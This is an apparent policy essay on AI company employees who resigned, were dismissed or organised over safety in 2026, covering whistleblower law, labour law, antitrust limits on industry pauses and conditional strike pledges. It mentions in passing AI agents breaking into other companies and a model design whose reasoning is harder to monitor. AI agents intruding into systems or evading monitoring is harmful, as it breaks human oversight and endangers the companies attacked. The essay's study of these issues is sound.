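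Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Newton, in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), attributes his departure to distress about the pace of progress and Anthropic's part in it, and says he left to study poetry.

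Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she announced her resignation in a New York Times essay comparing OpenAI with Facebook. CNN (2026) quotes her warning that the technology could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

Neither said publicly how much equity they gave up, and neither departure had an obvious effect on company policy. Fifteen days after Sharma resigned, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The company had probably been working on the new policy for some time, so his departure is unlikely to have hastened the change.

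Hitzig's complaint made clear what OpenAI should stop doing, but Sharma's letter contained nothing specific for Anthropic to fix, and people could read almost any worry into it.

### A second Pentagon deal at Google

In January 2026, after federal agents killed two people during immigration operations, a research scientist at Google DeepMind began campaigning against Google's sale of cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon then started pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, he tried to stop Google from agreeing. He feared that the military would use Google's models for autonomous weapons and mass profiling.

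The researcher thought Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might give in to ten people it couldn't easily replace, or even to one. He chose to appeal to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to block any deal without firm limits. The researcher also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer instead.

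Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its fight with the Pentagon over similar limits. The New York Times reported in March that signatures from Google staff had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Those officials remembered that Google had dropped Project Maven, so the 2018 protest still had some effect eight years later.

Google signed the deal anyway in April. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful government decisions. The researcher resigned without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI. He knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

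He believes Dean could have stopped it by threatening to leave. That is the earlier argument about hard-to-replace staff, but this case doesn't test it because outsiders don't know what Dean said in private. The researcher also thinks senior colleagues who signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons broke it by staying. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said its principles hadn't changed and that a more dangerous world required it to work with governments. His claim that the principles hadn't changed is hard to accept, since Google had deleted its ban on weapons the year before.

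### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 7 September 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

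Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. His complaint was about pace rather than misconduct, so De George's conditions for whistleblowing fit it badly.

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because none of it vested until staff had stayed for six. If he had waited until early November, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company's record listing. But he kept his OpenAI shares, so he gave up wealth he expected to receive rather than most of what he owned.

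Two senior colleagues backed Coxon without giving up their jobs or shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled young man.

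### Which effects people can trace to Coxon

Coxon's post had 159 million views by 10 September, and Hubinger's reply had another 41 million, according to Newton. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing an AI kill switch bill, which suggests that he already supported one.

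The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes further, crediting the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same bill. But IBTimes Australia describes Cruz and Bernie Sanders, two of the senators who spoke up that week, as working separately on legislation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also announced their bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned.

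TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* reports that some members of the House of Representatives asked its Speaker to cancel a planned recess until Congress acted on AI. The article then describes Coxon's resignation, but reports only that worries had grown in recent weeks.

The table sorts the main events by how strong their connection to Coxon is.

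| What happened | Connection to Coxon's post | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Marks warned of extinction | Strong: both were responding to him | Hubinger had given similar warnings for years |
| Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" | Strong: he cited the thread | Elon Musk had already told him the odds were 10–20% |
| Lieu urged Congress to pass the kill switch bill | Partial: he cited the post | By his own count, 738 earlier exhibits |
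| House members asked to cancel the recess | Weak: it came soon afterwards | Several weeks of growing worry |
| Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | None that he gave | The Hugging Face attack |
| AI executives called for a slower pace | Weak: it came soon afterwards | The attack, the July letter and OpenAI's own warnings |

The last row matters most because Coxon wanted a slower pace. KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) notes that, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, Amodei, Altman, Musk and others agreed on the need to slow down. Amodei published his essay five days after Coxon's post. He may have written it in response or already had a draft.

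OpenAI staff had also been issuing warnings. The company had published several worried blog posts that weekend, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written about the risks of self-improving AI. Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's research vice-president Aidan Clark said he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon cited the recent hacking incidents as evidence of the danger. The same incidents may therefore have prompted both his resignation and the executives' call, in which case the executives might have spoken up without him.

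Timing probably mattered a great deal. When Sharma left the same company seven months earlier, he caused what Newton calls a "minor stir". Coxon's message was blunter and his colleagues confirmed it, but it also followed a summer of news reports about AI agents breaking into other companies. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

The money Mills gave up may have mattered less than people assume. When he revealed on 9 September that he had left before his equity vested, the post already had over 115 million views, nearly three-quarters of the 159 million that Newton reported the next day. So most of the first audience was probably reacting to the warning and the resignation, without knowing what he had lost. The sacrifice may still have made him more credible to reporters and politicians later.

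It is even harder to say whether his departure slowed Anthropic. He withheld his own labour, but he had worked there for only a few months, and nobody outside the company knows who took over his work or how long that took.

### The OpenAI shares he kept

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and added, "I like money, bro." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also said, more seriously, that he would donate the money if he thought for a moment that it would change anything.

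Cohen's reply to people who call their gift too small to matter applies here. Coxon had also accepted that giving it away would strengthen his public case, so he could hardly say it would achieve nothing.

A few days later, after much ridicule online, Coxon promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations. He didn't say which ones, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He also hasn't disclosed how many shares he has, and OpenAI has not yet listed, so outsiders can't tell how large the gift will be or when he will make it. His pledge is much more than a fair share of the kind Murphy describes, since he promised the full value without waiting for his former colleagues.

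People who stayed have also made large pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would keep an average of $4 billion each, so their gift would be much larger than Coxon's but probably a smaller sacrifice. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", which is a reason to count gifts when people make them rather than when they pledge them.

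At Stanford, Coxon also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out returning to an AI company. By 19 November, he was planning to work for a non-profit and believed that only political action could slow the companies down. His doubts are reasonable, since his estimate of his own influence is as hard to check as anyone else's.

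### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI in October

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its main safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He explained his reasons in an October essay in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objected that the company releases systems first and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge.

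He told Scott Simon in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that AI agents that act in the world need the kind of backup systems that stop one tired mechanic from causing a plane crash. This complaint is more practical than a general fear of AI, and someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could agree with it.

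Robinson had probably vested a good part of his shares after so long, so he mostly gave up future pay by leaving. OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold models back when necessary, and it had just finished an 11-day pause. In November, it let in more outside evaluators, but it had promised this before Robinson's essay.

OpenAI dismissed three other safety employees at about the same time. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives both accounts:

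- **Balesni** had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
- **Korbak** was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. He says OpenAI dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
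- **Wang** says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.
- **OpenAI** says that all three broke its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

The three didn't choose to lose their jobs, so they didn't make the kind of sacrifice Coxon did. They later sent OpenAI's safety leaders a letter asking the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with others. A research leader at OpenAI wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

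Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI didn't, and in November METR was one of the four outside groups it announced. The publicity may have helped, or OpenAI may never have intended to end the relationship. The three also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety, but OpenAI hasn't published that information.

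Wang had also influenced the debate without giving anything up. According to the letter, she coined "pacing" to mean slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and more than a thousand people then signed an open letter that used the word.

### How often employees pay for speaking up

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens to employees who speak up. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees publicly named as having exposed a fraud, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

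The 82% figure may not apply to most AI workers who go public. Fraud can lead to fines and prison, so a company has strong reasons to punish whoever reveals it. An engineer who says the industry is moving too fast threatens her employer less, particularly if her chief executive agrees. The figure also leaves out people who stayed anonymous and people who persuaded a manager to stop the fraud before anyone outside heard of it.

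Dyck and colleagues found that money matters too. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where those who report fraud against the government can often claim part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that some people stay silent because speaking up would cost them money, and would speak if somebody covered the loss.

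Doteveryone, a British think tank, surveyed 1,010 technology workers in the UK for *People, Power and Technology* (2019). The last column below is the product of the other two.

| | Had seen a decision they thought could harm people or society | Of those, left their company as a result | Share of the whole group who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology workers | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| People working in AI | 59% | 27% | 16% |

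By people's own accounts, leaving a job over a harmful product was already fairly common in 2019. The 16% is a rough figure because AI workers were a small part of the sample and were describing the products of 2019. People may also remember a departure as more principled than it was, for example if they had a better offer elsewhere. Even if the true figure is half as high, only a tiny fraction of these people can have appeared in the news.

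In "It's about power" (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues looked more closely at what prevents people from acting on ethical concerns. They surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from a single bug to whether a whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they depended on the job or because their employers had reasons to carry on. People with strong ethical concerns were probably more likely to take part, so the study is better evidence of what stops them from acting than of how many there are.

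### Quiet departures and objections that succeed

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up", without any coordination. This is one person's count, and some of the roughly 14 who left may have had other reasons. Only a few of them explained their decision in public, so a count of public resignation letters would have missed many of the departures.

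Quiet departures may also have little effect. If seven people leave one by one over several months, the company has time to replace each of them, and colleagues may not notice that they left for the same reason. The same seven could cause a crisis by leaving together and saying why.

Successful objections are even harder to see. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been successful. It officially blamed a lack of resources. Bloomberg News, which saw records that referred to an internal ethics review, reported that the decision followed the review. Without those records, the public would have had no reason to connect the withdrawal to ethics. Google withdrew two months before it signed the deal that drove the DeepMind researcher out.

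An employee who gets what she asked for has no reason to resign, so public resignations come disproportionately from people whose objections failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees object to something at work. Managers give 400 of them what they want, 550 get nowhere and stay, and 50 get nowhere and leave, two of them publicly. A newspaper reader sees only those two. She may conclude that objecting inside a company is pointless, although it worked for 40% of those who tried, and she will think leaving is far rarer than it is.

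The people who go public may also be unusually able to afford it. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably vested their shares. A new hire with a mortgage and a work visa may have the same worries but is much less likely to go public with them.

AI companies could provide better figures without naming anyone. Each could publish how many employees raised a safety objection in a year, how many of those objections led to a change, and how many employees gave safety as a reason for leaving. The companies would be counting their own critics, so an outside evaluator would need to check the numbers.

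## Legal protection and joint action by staff

Suppose an engineer on $300,000 a year reports a dangerous flaw, loses her job for it and takes a year to find another. She loses $300,000 in pay. If a court later makes the company repay her, she still goes through an anxious year, but people can reasonably ask more of her than if she had to bear the loss herself. What she owes therefore depends partly on the law and on whether her colleagues will act with her.

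### Who can safely report a danger

Three sets of rules matter most to AI workers, and one of them is still only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill |
| Who can use it | Staff whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
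| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | The employer or a public authority, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power to act |
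| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law | The job back, double back pay and damages |

California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a high enough chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert help with a biological weapon.

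SB 53's staff protections may not cover a capability researcher who discovers that a colleague faked a safety test. But SB 53 also forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and California's older, general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. The general law would therefore probably protect the researcher if she reported the fake result after the company published it.

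Large developers must also let the staff SB 53 covers report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers must send the employee who reported monthly updates and give directors quarterly summaries. This makes it easier to try internal channels first, as De George's conditions for going public require. But an internal report may also help the company identify an employee who later leaks. Scott Alexander warns on Astral Codex Ten that companies can easily guess that the person who complained in March is the one who leaked in May.

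The EU rules give the most protection to employees who go public. An employee can go public if she has reported the breach to an authority and it has not acted within three months (six in some cases), or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. If the company then dismisses her, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it protects an engineer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

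Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress with support from both parties. The National Whistleblower Center still listed the Senate and House versions as pending in September 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Under the bill, the engineer earning $300,000 could recover $600,000 for her lost year of pay, plus interest. With a 50% chance of winning, she would break even on average. If she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, she might never get them back. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note that courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to cover it explicitly. As drafted, the bill protects salaries much better than the equity that keeps senior AI staff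 quiet.

### What stays unprotected

Suppose a company tests a model for four weeks before releasing it, as its published framework allows, but an engineer thinks the tests need twelve. The company has broken no law. SB 53 might protect her if she reports evidence of a specific catastrophic danger, but probably not if she reports only a general belief that four weeks is too short.

In a 2024 open letter covered by CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The federal bill would go further by covering a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete that phrase because an employer could call almost any response appropriate.

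The bill also leaves out several people and actions that matter here:

- An employee who refuses an order. Gitau and colleagues would protect her only if she reasonably believed the order was unlawful, which would not help the engineer who wants twelve weeks.
- An employee who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, as Coxon did.
- An outside evaluator who has no employment contract with the developer. That could include METR's researchers at Anthropic, who may see more than most of its staff.
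- A foreign employee whose visa depends on her job, since the bill doesn't mention immigration status.

No whistleblower law compensates an employee for shares she forfeits by resigning voluntarily. An employee who wants to leave over the pace of AI, or to refuse lawful work on the next model, has to find help elsewhere, most obviously from her colleagues.

### When two employees are enough

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962, the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore, even though they had no union and had not waited for the company to fix the heating.

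The law protects workers who act together only if their purpose is connected closely enough to their interests as employees. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed workers to campaign about wider political issues that affected them, but said the connection to their interests could become too weak. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company recording their computer use to train AI, which is plainly an issue of working conditions. *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (Andrias) describes a letter in which more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. That letter was mainly about what the military would do to other people, so the law may not protect it.

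A 2004 decision by the National Labor Relations Board shows how strict the test can be. Two nurses in Orchard Park, New York, had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The Board decided that the law didn't protect the call because they had made it for the patients' sake, not their own. A strike "until AI is safe" is open to the same objection, because strikers acting for the public's sake would not be engaged in a labour dispute.

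### Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026, Alexander argued for organising as an alternative to resigning. A comment on *What if AI safety employees unionised* explains that an employee who resigns loses all her bargaining power with the company, while a group that threatens to strike keeps some.

He suggests demands that are about both safety and work, such as the size of safety teams, outside audits or protection for whistleblowers. His best example is self-improving AI, because it threatens researchers' own jobs. Job loss is a conventional labour complaint, so colleagues who find extinction far-fetched could support it. He also considers the argument that the end of the world would worsen working conditions at AI companies, but concedes that it probably wouldn't succeed in court.

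Alexander's boldest proposal is that staff at rival companies agree to refuse the same work. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They object, and Sam Altman answers that Anthropic will build one if they don't. The researchers then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If the Anthropic staff say yes, both groups can refuse, and neither company needs to fear that the other will get ahead. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build one, but he hopes that such a deal would give governments something to adopt.

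Most of his account of labour law is right, but it is too optimistic in a few places.

Two employees acting together can be enough for protection under the US National Labor Relations Act, but the Act excludes supervisors and managers. A senior researcher who assigns work and uses her own judgement to direct a team may count as a supervisor. So the staff who are hardest to replace may have the least protection from being dismissed for organising.

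Refusing to work on one design is also riskier than striking, because the Board doesn't normally protect employees who reject part of their job while the company pays them for the rest. The OpenAI researchers would be better protected if they all walked out over a workplace issue than if they stayed at their desks and declined to work on the looped transformer.

During a lawful strike over pay or conditions, a company can hire permanent replacements, but the strikers remain employees and have a right to return when suitable jobs open up. Alexander is therefore slightly wrong to say that the company can fill strikers' jobs and then fire them. Workers who strike against the company's own breach of labour law can usually get their jobs back at once.

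Alexander has better support for his claim that staff can strike over an issue unrelated to work if they accept the risk of dismissal. In 1982, the Supreme Court refused to let a federal court order Florida dockers to load goods for the Soviet Union, which they were boycotting over its invasion of Afghanistan. A company would therefore find it hard to get a court to end a political strike. It could still dismiss the strikers, but he is relying on the company not daring to.

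Staff outside the United States have different rights. British law, for example, governs the disputes of Google DeepMind's workers in Britain, who voted to unionise in May 2026, partly over military work. In America, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, according to Andrias, so most AI researchers there would be organising for the first time.

### Why companies fear an agreement to slow down

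Anthropic and OpenAI worried that they could face antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause, according to two people quoted in a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. They have reason to worry, because American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including most agreements not to make a product, and anyone the agreement harmed can sue for three times the damage.

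A good motive is little defense under antitrust law. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) discusses a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, saying that exceptions for dangerous products "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The argument for slowing an AI race is very similar.

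O’Keefe finds a narrow opening for professional codes. A court might weigh the benefits of a code against its harm to competition if:

1. A professional body issues it.
2. It doesn't directly affect prices or the amount produced.
3. It corrects a market failure, such as customers' inability to tell whether an AI system is safe.

The third condition requires a benefit to customers, so protecting bystanders wouldn't satisfy it. O'Keefe claims only that lawyers could reasonably argue that a court should weigh the code's benefits and harms instead of condemning it automatically, and winning that argument wouldn't make the code legal. The American Medical Association persuaded a court in 1983 to weigh its ban on working with chiropractors in this way, but it still lost the case.

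A rule against signing reports on tests the signer hasn't seen fits the legal opening fairly well, but a shared promise to wait twelve weeks before every release fits badly because it limits when companies can sell their products.

Companies can do several things without this risk. Each can slow down alone, because the law on agreements doesn't cover a decision a company makes by itself. They can lobby together for a law that slows them all, and American courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

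A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is legally riskier. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal how a price war might end. An AI company that wants to publish a conditional promise about safety should get legal advice first, but the cost of a lawyer is a poor reason not to try.

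Alexander expects agreements between groups of employees to get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. The Supreme Court broadly supported this in 1941 for unions that pursue their own interests and don't combine with outsiders such as employers. Four years later, a New York electricians' union lost its antitrust exemption because it had worked with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors' products out of the city.

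The two-company refusal is therefore at greatest legal risk if executives quietly arrange it, as Alexander recognises. It might also lose the exemption if its only aim is public safety, since the exemption is meant to protect workers' own interests. Alexander would still be excited by borderline cases, partly because he expects weak penalties and thinks powerful AI may arrive before a court decides. But triple damages aren't obviously a weak penalty, and employees with valuable shares would be worth suing.

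### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Some workers have started to organise. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff the week Coxon resigned. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, according to The Irish Times. Mishkin urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

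According to Alexander, the Coalition supports employees who want to organise and is looking into other ways for them to work together. It is not a union that companies must bargain with. Alexander also mentions Psst, a separate non-profit that gives legal advice to tech workers who are thinking of resigning or blowing the whistle.

Even modest help can reduce a worker's sacrifice, because someone who is afraid to raise the subject with colleagues will struggle to find a lawyer or ten coworkers who agree with her. The dismissals at OpenAI in October probably made that fear worse. But the Coalition can't reinstate anyone or replace lost shares, so its help doesn't make a ruinous choice easy.

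### How a conditional pledge works

People who sign a conditional pledge promise to act once a stated number of people have signed. If too few sign, nobody has to act.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) says that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Suppose an organiser asks them to strike for a month over outside audits, and each would join only if the strike reached a certain size. The split below, by minimum size, is invented.

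| Smallest group she would join, including herself | Number of employees |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 94 |
| None of any size | 100 |

Without a pledge, nobody strikes, because even the boldest 30 won't start alone. If the organiser sets the threshold at 100, the first two groups sign and 100 people strike. At 200, the third group also signs and 200 people strike. At 300, only 294 people sign, so the pledge fails. Instead of guessing a threshold, the organiser could ask each person how large the strike must be for her to join, then announce the largest group that is big enough for everyone in it, which here is 200.

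Through the pledge, 200 people learned that they would not be acting alone. In an assurance game, where each person is willing to act if enough others do, that is what they need to know. The pledge didn't change anyone's opinion about AI or about how much to sacrifice, and this kind of coordination doesn't require a regulator.

### Where a pledge can fail

If the company sees the first 12 names on the list, it can pressure those people before the other 188 sign. A lawyer could keep the names confidential until enough people have signed, but signers would have to trust her count, and she would have to verify that they are employees without using their work email. The law may protect their planning if it concerns working conditions, but keeping the list secret is still safer than relying on a lawsuit.

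People may also break their promise to strike. Suppose a tenth of each group, 20 people in all, backs out on the first day, leaving 180. If the rest stick to their original numbers, the 90 who wanted at least 200 strikers go back to work. That leaves 90 strikers, so the 63 who wanted at least 100 leave too. The last 27 wanted at least 30, so they also leave and the strike ends.

Real people are less rigid, and some would keep their pledge out of loyalty. Still, a pledge is more reliable when the signers can't easily back out. A pledge to donate shares could take effect automatically, through instructions given to a broker in advance. Because a pledge to resign can't work that way, its threshold should probably be well above the smallest group that would be useful.

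Companies outside the pledge are a harder problem because they can take over the work that staff refuse. Suppose OpenAI's staff refuse 10 units of risky work. Anthropic takes over 5 units and other developers take over 3, all equally risky, so total risk falls by only 2. If staff at both companies refuse 10 units each, Anthropic no longer takes over any of OpenAI's work. If the other developers still take over 3 of every 10 units refused, total risk falls by 14. But if those developers expand and take over 9 of every 10, total risk again falls by only 2, although twice as many people have put their jobs at risk.

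Signers can't know how far outsiders will expand. They could limit their losses by pledging to refuse the work for three months and renewing the pledge only if enough staff at another company have joined.
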